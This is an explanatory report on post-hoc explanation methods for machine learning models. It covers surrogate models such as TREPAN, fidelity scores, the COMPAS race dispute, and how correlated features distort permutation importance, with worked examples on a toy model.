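# Four families of post-hoc explanation for AI models and how each fails

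## Post-hoc explanation and its four families

Post-hoc explanation means working out how a finished AI model arrives at its outputs, without changing the model. A bank may need an explanation when its model rejects a loan application, and a hospital may need one when its model marks a tissue sample as cancerous. One common classification, which grew out of two surveys from 2019 and 2020, divides the methods into four families: simplification, feature importance, local explanations and visualisation.

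### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

A trained model is a function that takes in features and returns a prediction. A feature is one input, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or a word in a sentence. The function contains parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts automatically until the predictions fit a large collection of past cases.

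Some trained models are short enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints in full a model that predicts whether the police will arrest a person within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors.

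A single prediction from a large neural network can take millions of multiplications, with non-linear steps between the layers (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*). Anyone who has the file can look up every number in it, but nobody can hold the whole calculation in mind and see why it came out at 0.7 and not 0.3. Researchers call such a model a black box. Rudin also uses the term for secret models. She thinks COMPAS is a black box only in that second sense, because its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it.

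Many post-hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original model's outputs. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate, or any other explanation, reproduces the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. The set matters because a surrogate that matches the model on last year's loan applicants may do much worse on kinds of applicants the bank has not seen before.

Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, because a surrogate that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and the original would be unnecessary. A surrogate must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and users can't tell which cases those are. High fidelity also doesn't prove that the two models use the same features. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated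 with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, even though the original model never uses race.

This is a good argument against surrogates, but it does not apply to every post-hoc method. Some methods only change an input and report the model's new output, and Molnar counts these as faithful to the raw predictions. But a researcher still decides which inputs to change and how to summarise the results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a 2026 review, treats explanations in general as outputs of the explanation method rather than of the model.

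Researchers disagree about how often anyone needs a black box. Rudin had not met a high-stakes application that required one, and wants people to build readable models instead. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, are more open to black boxes. In the 2021 journal version, they advise trying a readable model first and using a black box with explanations if the readable one performs badly.

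### What each family is for

Belle and Papantonis illustrate the methods with a fictional data scientist, Jane, who builds a model to decide on loans. Her readable models are not accurate enough, so she chooses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Her colleagues at the bank then keep asking questions, and she cannot answer them all with a single method.

**Feature importance** methods give each feature a score. People use them to find out, for example, which facts about an applicant counted in a particular decision. The output is a list of numbers: salary 0.4, missed payments 0.3, age 0.05. A score can be global, describing the model's behaviour over all its inputs, or local, describing its behaviour at or near one input. An attribution is a local score that a method assigns to a feature as its share in one prediction.

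Next they ask how the model would respond to a different salary. Jane plots the model's output against salary, keeping everything else about the applicant fixed. **Visualisation** covers plots like this, which show how a model's output changes with a feature, and heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image by how much they mattered.

Then the model rejects an applicant whom the bank's experts would have accepted. Jane asks why, and finds that the applicant had missed one payment and that the model would have approved the loan if there had been none. This is a **local explanation**, which accounts for one output, or for outputs in a small region around one case, and may not hold for other cases.

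Finally, the colleagues want rules for the whole model, to check that it has learned nothing undesirable. Jane extracts the most robust rules from the forest's trees. This is **simplification**, the family of methods that produce something short, such as a rule list or a small decision tree, that behaves roughly like the large model.

### Where the grouping comes from

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 contributions. They separated models that are transparent by themselves from models that need post-hoc explanation, and listed six types of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisation, local explanations, examples, simplification and feature relevance (their name for feature importance). They wrote that each type corresponds to a common way people explain things to one another.

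Belle and Papantonis took over the six types a year later. Their journal version has a table of advantages and disadvantages that leaves out text, and without its row on examples it gives the four families:

| Family | Advantages, according to Belle and Papantonis | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | A simple surrogate explains the opaque model; results such as rules are easy to understand | The surrogate may approximate the model badly, and has limitations of its own |
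| Feature importance | Gives the importance of each feature in a decision; some methods have theoretical guarantees | Sensitive to highly correlated features; approximations can have side effects, such as results that depend on the order of the features |
| Local explanations | Describe the model's behaviour around one case | Do not carry over to the whole model; a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation; "local" is hard to define |
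| Visualisation | Easier to communicate to a non-technical audience; mostly intuitive and not hard to implement | Can show only so many features at once; a person has to inspect the plot and interpret it |

Belle and Papantonis add that many visualisations assume features are independent and may distort the results when they are not. They also observe that importance scores do not show how features interact.

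This table deserves little weight by itself. In a footnote, Belle and Papantonis concede that, without experimental comparisons, their frameworks offer only an intuitive picture. Some entries are also imprecise. In the table, feature importance applies to single cases, yet the same article describes a much older method that produces a global score by shuffling a feature's values across a whole dataset and measuring how much worse the model performs. The article also reports that people mostly judge a surrogate by comparing its accuracy with the original's. This is a weak test, because two yes-or-no models can each be right in 80% of cases and still disagree in 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different cases. Measuring fidelity, which means comparing the two models' outputs directly, would expose the disagreement.

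The families also overlap. LIME (2016) fits a simple model to the black box around one prediction. Belle and Papantonis classify it as simplification, although it explains single predictions, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify it as both simplification and local explanation. SHAP (2017) divides one prediction among the features, and both surveys classify it as feature relevance. Molnar groups LIME and SHAP together as attribution methods. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also note that almost all visualisation methods that work on any model are used with feature relevance techniques, which supply the numbers displayed.

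The four families overlap because their names describe different aspects of a method. "Simplification" is a technique, "local" is a scope, feature importance is a kind of result, and visualisation is a way of presenting a result. LIME could go in any of the four, because it fits a simple model near one case, gets a weight for each feature and usually presents the weights as a bar chart.

*ReasonX* (2026) has a tidier scheme, which sorts post-hoc methods by whether they use the model's internals (model-specific) or only its inputs and outputs (model-agnostic), and by whether they are local or global. But it puts LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP in the same category, even though the typical complaints about LIME concern which inputs count as near and those about SHAP concern how to handle correlated features. The four families separate these complaints, so this report treats LIME as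 a local explanation and SHAP as feature importance. It treats heatmaps as visualisation, since a person has to look at one and decide what it means. The four families don't cover explanations by text, or explanations by example, which show a person representative or influential cases from the training data.

### A toy model with two correlated features

Correlated features cause trouble in more than one family, and a very small model is enough to see why. Take

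f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂.

Nobody needs an explanation of this model, which is what makes it useful: anyone can check whatever a method reports about it.

Both features are standard normal. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 95% of its values lie between −2 and 2. Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two features follow a straight line together, with 0 for no such tendency. Here it is 0.9. To produce a pair of this kind, draw x₁ and then set

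x₂ = 0.9 x₁ + 0.436 z,

where z is a further standard normal number, independent of x₁, and 0.436 is the square root of 1 − 0.9². Multiplying by x₁ gives f = 0.9 x₁² + 0.436 x₁z. The average of x₁² is 1 and the average of x₁z is 0, so f has mean 0.9. The variance of x₁² is 2, the variance of x₁z is 1, and the two terms are uncorrelated, so f has variance 0.81 × 2 + 0.19 × 1 = 1.81.

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are both 2, so the model outputs 4. Dividing this output between the features first requires a baseline, the reference input or average against which a method measures an attribution. The amount to divide is 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 if the baseline is the model's average output, or 4 − 0 = 4 if it is the model's output at the average input, f(0, 0). Neither baseline is wrong, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists others, including a random training example and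 a blurred copy of an image.

The second decision is how to handle missing features. To find the effect of x₁, a method typically keeps x₁ and fills in x₂ with other values. Molnar describes model-agnostic methods in general as having four steps: sample data, alter it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. Filling in x₂ is part of the second step, and there are two main ways to do it.

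Marginal averaging fills in x₂ from all the values it takes in the data, regardless of x₁. Those values average 0, so when x₁ is 2, the model's average output is 2 × 0 = 0. Conditional averaging uses only values of x₂ that are plausible when x₁ is 2. Those values average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the average output is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. The same model and the same x₁ therefore give 0 or 3.6, depending on the averaging method. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree only when the features are independent.

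The objection to marginal averaging is that it creates off-data points, combinations of feature values that real data almost never contain. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls them off-manifold inputs. One example is the point (2, −2). Neither value is unusual alone, but when x₁ is 2, real values of x₂ scatter around 1.8 with a standard deviation of only 0.436, so −2 is almost nine standard deviations away. With x₁ at 2, about 69% of the values that marginal averaging fills in for x₂ are more than three of these standard deviations from 1.8, compared with about 0.3% among real pairs.

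This does little harm for the toy model, since its formula holds everywhere and f(2, −2) is −4. But a trained model has no formula that anyone chose, and its training data contained nothing near such a point. Its output there is therefore an extrapolation, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out. An average over many such outputs may be a poor guide to how the model treats real cases.

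Conditional averaging avoids these points, but its result also reflects how the features are correlated. The 3.6 is high partly because an x₁ of 2 is good evidence that x₂ is high too. A model that just returned x₂ would have a conditional average of 1.8 here, so x₁ would look influential even though the model ignores it. The conditional distribution is also hard to estimate with many features, whereas marginal averaging needs only a sample of the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* takes the sensible view that the choice depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or the data, and uses marginal replacement by default. In the study behind *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the variant that analysts found clearest fills in each missing feature independently of all the others, which makes the off-data problem worse.

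## Simplification: copying a model with a simpler one, from the 1990s

Simplification is the oldest of the four families. Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks by the late 1980s, but the early methods either required a special kind of network or assumed that each of the network's internal units works like an on-off switch. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented a more general algorithm, TREPAN. It needs only the network's outputs, so it can also copy other kinds of opaque model.

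### How TREPAN copies a network

TREPAN produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a predicted class. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm learns from past cases and their true outcomes. TREPAN learns from the network's predictions instead. With the settings that Craven and Shavlik used, it works like this:

1. Ask the network to classify every training example, and use its answers in place of the true outcomes.
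2. Choose which end point of the tree, or leaf, to extend. Each leaf gets the score reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. The leaf with the highest score offers the most room for improvement, so it comes first.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples arrive at that leaf, generate more inputs and ask the network to classify those as well.
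4. Find the question that best separates the network's classes at the leaf. It can have the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", which TREPAN builds by starting from the best single condition and adding others.
5. Leave a leaf alone once there is at least 95% confidence that the network gives the same class to 95% or more of the inputs there. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

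The third step is the main difference from ordinary tree-growing. Each question divides the remaining examples, so an ordinary algorithm has to choose the questions near the bottom of the tree based on very few examples. TREPAN avoids this shortage by using the network to classify as many new examples as it needs.

When TREPAN generates inputs, it ignores correlations between features, just as marginal averaging does, and so creates off-data points. It draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution in the training data, subject only to the questions already answered on the way to the leaf. In the toy model, at a leaf for inputs with x₁ above 1.5, the generated values of x₂ would average 0, while the real ones average about 1.7. TREPAN may therefore use some of its 15 questions to describe how the network treats inputs that never occur.

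Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on four tasks. They used real test examples kept out of training to measure fidelity and accuracy, which is agreement with the true outcomes. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from data.

| Task | Examples | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
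| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 468 | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions of DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On every task, TREPAN's tree was less accurate than the network but more accurate than C4.5's tree, and the lead over C4.5 was statistically significant on all tasks except promoters. TREPAN's trees were small, with 9 to 12 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5 on the protein-coding task. Craven and Shavlik used the size of a tree as a proxy for how easy it is to understand, but did not test this on readers. Questions with several conditions are harder to follow than questions with one, and TREPAN's promoter trees had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's.

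The promoter result looks odd because the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. With two possible classes, the percentages imply that both were wrong on about 3.8% of the examples. The network was wrong on 9.4%, so the tree reproduced about 40% of the network's mistakes and got the rest of those examples right. This makes the tree fine for prediction but bad for finding out why the network goes wrong, which is a common reason for wanting an explanation.

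A year later, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) extended the tests to groups of networks that predict together, a network for exchange rates, and one that controls elevators.

### The general recipe and its two scores

A tree from TREPAN is a global surrogate. (Engineers also use "surrogate" for a fast emulator of a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that such an emulator need not be readable.) The general recipe for a global surrogate is simpler than TREPAN. Researchers record the model's outputs on a set of inputs, usually the training data, and fit a readable model, such as a small tree or a linear formula, to those outputs. They then measure the readable model's fidelity on inputs not used in the fitting.

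For a model that outputs classes, the usual score is label agreement, the percentage of inputs to which the surrogate and the model give the same class. A surrogate can score high without explaining anything if the model gives almost every input the same class. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained a network to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam, and adjusted it until its pass rates were nearly equal across racial groups. More than 99% of its predictions were then "pass", so a surrogate that always answered "pass" would agree with it over 99% of the time.

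For a model f that outputs numbers, the usual score for a surrogate g is R-squared, measured against the model's outputs:

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)).

A perfect copy has an R-squared of 1. A surrogate that always returns the model's average output scores 0, although a constant answer like this can score high on label agreement. A surrogate less accurate than that constant answer gets a negative score.

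A surrogate of the wrong type can fail completely, as a linear surrogate, g = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, does on the toy model, f = x₁ × x₂. Changing the sign of both features gives an equally likely case with the same output, since 2 × 2 and (−2) × (−2) are both 4, so f has no overall upward or downward trend in either feature. The best slopes are therefore both 0, and the best constant is the model's mean output, 0.9. The average squared error then equals the output's variance, 1.81, so R² = 1 − 1.81/1.81 = 0. Someone who looked only at the slopes would conclude that neither feature matters, although f depends on both.

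In this case, the score at least indicates a problem. A different surrogate for the same model, g = 0.9x₁², does not use x₂. The previous section wrote f as 0.9x₁² + 0.436x₁z, so this surrogate omits only the second term, which has a variance of 0.19. Its R-squared is 1 − 0.19/1.81, or about 0.90. It scores well because x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁ in the data, but it misrepresents which features the model uses.

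### What an average can hide

Both scores are averages over a set of inputs. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model on 99% of cases in nine tenths of a population and on 60% in the remaining tenth. Its overall agreement is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%, which most people would consider good. Yet about four fifths of the disagreements fall on the smaller group, where, for a yes-or-no decision, the surrogate agrees with the model not much more often than a coin toss would.

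The fitting does not always correct this either. TREPAN chooses which leaf to split next using a score that gives more weight to leaves with more inputs. A leaf with 1% of the inputs and 60% fidelity scores 0.004, while one with 90% of the inputs and 99% fidelity scores 0.009. If the tree reaches its size limit before TREPAN splits the small leaf, that leaf stays at 60% fidelity.

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how large such gaps are in practice. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) on each of four datasets, which covered income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They then copied each model with two kinds of global surrogate: a small decision tree and an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. None of the models received the group labels.

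The largest gaps were in the bar exam data, which distinguish five racial groups. The additive model's agreement with the neural network was 13.5 percentage points lower for the worst-served group than on average, and the tree's was 11.5 points lower. In the other three datasets, which have two groups each, no group was more than 1.5 points below average. The worst-served group was not always the minority. Because the gaps vary so much, a developer has to measure them in each case.

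These gaps between groups are also hard to remove. Giving each group equal weight in the data used to fit the trees did not consistently reduce them. Making the bar exam network itself less biased reduced the tree's average gap in label agreement from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in how well the tree ranks cases rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

These gaps matter most when someone uses a surrogate to check whether a model is fair. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, while its surrogate approves 62% of men and 47% of women. The surrogate shows a gap of 15 points, but the real gap is 10. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the gap always equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups, here +2 and −3 points. Errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out, so a surrogate can disagree with the model often and still get the gap right.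 Even a few disagreements can distort the gap if they are all in the same direction, so label agreement alone can't show whether the surrogate's gap is accurate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveyed over 300 publications and concluded that the fairness of explanations had still received comparatively little attention.

### How accurate copies are, and where they fail

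In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) trained neural networks on 25 public two-class datasets and fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions. On test data, the trees' fidelity (how often they agreed with the networks) averaged 88.3%, ranging from 71.5% to 98.1% across datasets. The trees were slightly less accurate than the networks, averaging 77.9% against 80.6%.

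Those test cases came from the same source as the training data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, asked what happens on new kinds of input. They worked with small Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and simplified the network itself instead of fitting a tree to its outputs. (Researchers have since built replacement models for parts of much larger language models.)

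In their first experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained a network to complete sequences of brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. It does this with attention, which determines which earlier symbols influence the prediction. The researchers then compressed the vectors that control attention to as few as four dimensions. On arrangements of brackets that had appeared in training, the compressed network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the compressed version often gave different answers, so anyone who studied only the compressed version would have underestimated how well the original handled them.

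Another simplification would instead have led someone to overestimate the network. It made the network attend only to the single most relevant symbol. The simplified version matched the original on everything except sequences with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

The same problem appeared, less uniformly, in networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java code did not visibly worsen the match. The match worsened most when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one attention component, agreement on such names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. These were small networks, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one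 component at a time, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models.

The toy model shows why this happens. The surrogate 0.9x₁² has an R-squared of 0.90 because the two features have a correlation of 0.9. On new data where the features are independent, its R-squared falls to −2.4, far worse than a constant, even though the model hasn't changed. A surrogate can rely on patterns in the data that the model does not need, and it fails when those patterns change.

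A copy can also have high fidelity and still lose the model's accuracy advantage over simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate had an R-squared of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67.

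Arithmetic explains part of this. The surrogate leaves out 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the network's advantage over the ordinary linear model was only nine points, so nearly all of that advantage could lie in the missing 8%.

This does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model. Both are linear, so neither can represent the non-linear part of what the network learned. If the network's errors had no linear trend, the best linear copy of the network would be the same as the best linear model of the data. The difference between 0.67 and 0.78 must therefore come from network errors that the surrogate copied or from the way Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate, and the experiment does not separate the two.

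In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and for the top 10% of incomes. Yet its price predictions were clearly worse than the network's in the middle range and better at the top. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the network, not whether the network is right. A good copy of a bad model should make bad predictions, so this is a defect only if people mistake fidelity for accuracy.

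### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin warns that even an accurate surrogate may use different features from the model, and she thinks this happened in the public controversy over the COMPAS risk score.

ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 people. The regression predicted whether someone received a medium or high score instead of a low one, from their race, age group, sex, number of prior offences, type of charge and whether they reoffended within two years. The weight for being black was clearly positive, and ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score than white defendants who were alike on the other factors. In its main article, ProPublica said the test had "isolated the effect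 of race".

The 45% figure depends on the kind of defendant. The regression's published weights reproduce it for a man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony and has no prior or later offences. His chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. For the same man under 25, the chances are 44.6% and 56.4%, a relative difference of only 27%.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS is racially biased. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS score. The documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which each year of age lowers it by a fixed amount. If so, the lowest score at each age should fall along a straight line. In the Broward County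 data, it instead falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that.

They subtracted this age effect and used several kinds of model to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as a feature. For each model that used race, another without it was almost as accurate. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

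This is decent evidence against ProPublica's reading, but it has weaknesses. Adding race reduced the prediction error in all eight comparisons, by 1.5% to 3%. Rudin and colleagues also lacked the answers to many of the questions COMPAS uses, including all those about work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. They also criticise ProPublica for assuming a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's published table uses three age groups. The criticism still partly holds, because black defendants in these data tend to be younger. Within the group under 25, some of the effect of being 19 rather than 24 could show up as an effect of race.

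*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes a reply from Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS. Northpointe called the formula in its guide "clearly informal" and wrote that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that they were right about age. They also credit ProPublica for publishing its data and code, without which they could not have found the flaws.

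ProPublica's regression was probably never a surrogate in the usual sense, because one of its features is whether the person reoffended in the following two years, information that did not exist when COMPAS produced the score. The regression may well be correct as a description of a pattern in the scores. The mistake was to present that pattern as the effect of race inside the calculation. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would have prevented the confusion.

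ProPublica's other main finding, which did not depend on a regression, was that among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues object that this comparison ignores age and criminal history, but that dispute is about what counts as fair and does not involve a surrogate.

### Whether a copy with known errors is good enough

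Rudin's argument about the surrogate that is wrong in one case out of ten depends on users not knowing whether it is wrong in the case they are looking at. One possible reply is that they often can know. Users with access to the original model can run it and the surrogate on the same case and discard the surrogate's explanation if the two disagree. Someone can also measure the surrogate's error in advance for whole regions of inputs.

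Johansson and colleagues estimated a decision tree's fidelity to a network separately for each leaf. The simplest estimate is the share of training examples in the leaf that the network assigned to the class the leaf predicts. These estimates were too high, by 6 percentage points on average and by 19 on the worst dataset. The researchers therefore held back a third of the training data and used it to correct them. This reduced the average error to less than one point and gave each leaf a range for its fidelity. On all 25 datasets, the measured fidelity lay within the average range.

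They also applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will block an enzyme that breaks down drugs. One leaf of the tree covers molecules with a low logP, a measure related to how easily they dissolve in water. The tree predicts that these molecules will not block the enzyme, with a fidelity between 96% and 100%. Another leaf has a fidelity between 45% and 66% and is marked "indecisive". These separate ranges are much more useful than one overall figure for the tree, because a chemist can use the first rule and ignore the second.

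Johansson and colleagues go too far when they say that a user would "always know exactly" how good the copy is for every instance. The ranges are averages, so a leaf with 95% fidelity could contain a small group with only 60%. They also hold only for data like those used in the correction, and the results of Friedman and colleagues show how quickly fidelity can drop on other data.

Rudin's point about features also holds when the error is known. The surrogate 0.9x₁² has an R-squared of 0.90. When both features are 2, it returns 3.6 and the model returns 4, which is close enough for many purposes. If x₂ is changed to 1, the model's output falls to 2, but the surrogate still returns 3.6 because it doesn't include x₂. A surrogate with measured errors can summarize a model's predictions well for familiar cases, but a person who wants to know what would change a prediction should test the model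 itself.

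## Feature importance: permutation scores and correlated features, from 2001

Feature importance methods test the model itself instead of fitting a copy. The best-known global method is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests. It assumes that if a model relies on a feature, scrambling that feature's values should make its predictions worse.

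### How permutation importance works

The method needs cases with known outcomes, preferably ones not used in training. It also needs a loss, such as the squared error, which measures how wrong a prediction is.

1. Run the model on the cases and record its average loss.
2. Shuffle one feature, so that each case receives that feature's value from another case picked at random. Leave all other features as they are.
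3. Run the same model on the altered cases, without retraining it, and record the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

For a model f, a loss L and true outcomes y, the score of feature j is therefore

importanceⱼ = average of L(y, f(x with xⱼ shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x)).

Breiman's original version tests each tree on the cases left out of that tree's training sample, then averages the scores over the forest (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008, *Conditional variable importance for random forests*). Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs to the whole model rather than to each tree, so their version works for any model.

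### Two ways to shuffle the toy model

Correlation can change these scores enormously. Suppose the true outcome equals the toy model's output, x₁ × x₂, so the loss before shuffling is 0. If x₁′ is the value that replaces x₁, the squared error afterwards is (x₁′x₂ − x₁x₂)², which averages

average of x₁′²x₂² − 2 × average of x₁′x₁x₂² + average of x₁²x₂².

With free shuffling, which is a form of marginal averaging, x₁′ is independent of both original features. The first term is 1 × 1 = 1, and the second is 0 because x₁′ has mean 0. The third is the variance of f plus the square of its mean, 1.81 + 0.81 = 2.62. The score is 1 + 2.62 = 3.62.

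Conditional permutation draws x₁′ only from values that are plausible given x₂. For a fixed x₂, both x₁ and x₁′ have mean 0.9x₂ and variance 0.19, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.38. The squared error is x₂²(x₁′ − x₁)², and x₂² averages 1, so the score is 0.38.

If the features were independent, both methods would give 2. The correlation of 0.9 raises the free-shuffling score by 81% and lowers the other by 81%. A model that used no features and always output 0.9 would have a loss of 1.81, half the toy model's loss after free shuffling. That loss is high because many shuffled cases are off-data points such as (2, −2), where the model outputs −4 although real cases with x₂ = −2 usually have a positive outcome.

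### When the model has to extrapolate

A trained model also has to extrapolate at points unlike its training data. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from telescope data, where one feature is a density that researchers calculate from an image's brightness, width and length. Shuffling the density alone produces images whose density doesn't match those three measurements.

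Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, studied this with simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights from 0 to 1.5. Only features 1 and 2 were correlated.

In a linear regression, a feature's permutation score is twice its squared weight times its variance, regardless of correlation, so features 1 to 5 should score about the same. But when features 1 and 2 were strongly correlated, random forests and neural networks tended to rank them above features 3 to 5.

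To find out why, Hooker and colleagues trained 100 random forests on two correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome. Some trees split on the second feature because it is a good stand-in for the first. This does little harm on real data, where the two features nearly agree. But shuffling creates points unlike the data, where the features disagree and the forest's prediction depends partly on the second feature. Shuffling that feature therefore changes the predictions and makes it look important, even though it is irrelevant to the outcome. Neural networks had a different problem. The 100 networks trained on such data gave similar outputs near the data but widely varying outputs away from it.

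Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the ten-feature test with 2,000 examples, a correlation of 0.9 and 50 repetitions. This time, only the random forest inflated the scores of features 1 and 2. In the linear model and the neural network, which both fitted the data better, these features scored about 0.167, the same as for independent features. The distortion from extrapolation therefore depends on the model and on how well it fits. Borgonovo and colleagues still count 0.167 as too high because they compare it with the conditional score, 0.033.

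In a more alarming example with real data, they trained a linear regression with interaction terms to predict house values in 506 areas of Boston. Always predicting the mean would give a loss of about 84, the variance of the house values. Freely shuffling ZN, which measures how much land is zoned for large plots, raised the loss by about 220 and made ZN look like the most important feature. With a conditional method, its score fell to 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

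### Distortions specific to random forests

The way a forest grows its trees can also distort the scores, even when features are uncorrelated. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) simulated data with 120 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and five independent features: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Only the two-category feature was related to the outcome. When the probability of "yes" was 40% in one category and 60% in the other, a standard random forest gave this feature the highest permutation score in only 41% of 1,000 runs. With probabilities of 45% and 55%, it did so in 19% of runs, no better than picking one of the five features at random.

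A feature with 20 categories offers a huge number of possible splits, and some of them look good by chance. The trees therefore choose such features too often, which makes the features' scores vary widely around zero and sometimes exceed the informative feature's score. Using trees that account for the number of categories, and growing them on samples drawn without replacement, raised the two success rates to 73% and 37%.

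A year later, Strobl and colleagues turned to correlation. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of 12 features, of which the first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another:

| Features | Correlated with one another? | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Yes | 5, 5, 2, 0 |
| 5 to 8 | No | −5, −5, −2, 0 |
| 9 to 12 | No | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Across 500 runs, free shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features compared with their weights. Even feature 4, which has no effect of its own, scored higher because it resembles features 1 and 2. This was again partly because the trees often split early on features 3 and 4 as stand-ins for features 1 and 2.

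The proposed remedy, a conditional version for forests, divides the cases into cells using the cut points a tree already contains for the correlated features, and shuffles only within each cell. Features 1 and 2 then scored almost the same as features 5 and 6. Features 3 and 4 scored lower than before, but still too high.

Strobl and colleagues considered this a better reflection of the true pattern, because features 1, 2, 5 and 6 have weights of equal size. But a fully conditional score would not be equal for these four features. Hooker and colleagues show that, for a linear model, this score is proportional to the variance a feature has left once the other features are known. For features 1 and 2, only 13% of their variance is left, so they should score about an eighth as much as features 5 and 6. The cells were probably too coarse to remove most of the correlation.

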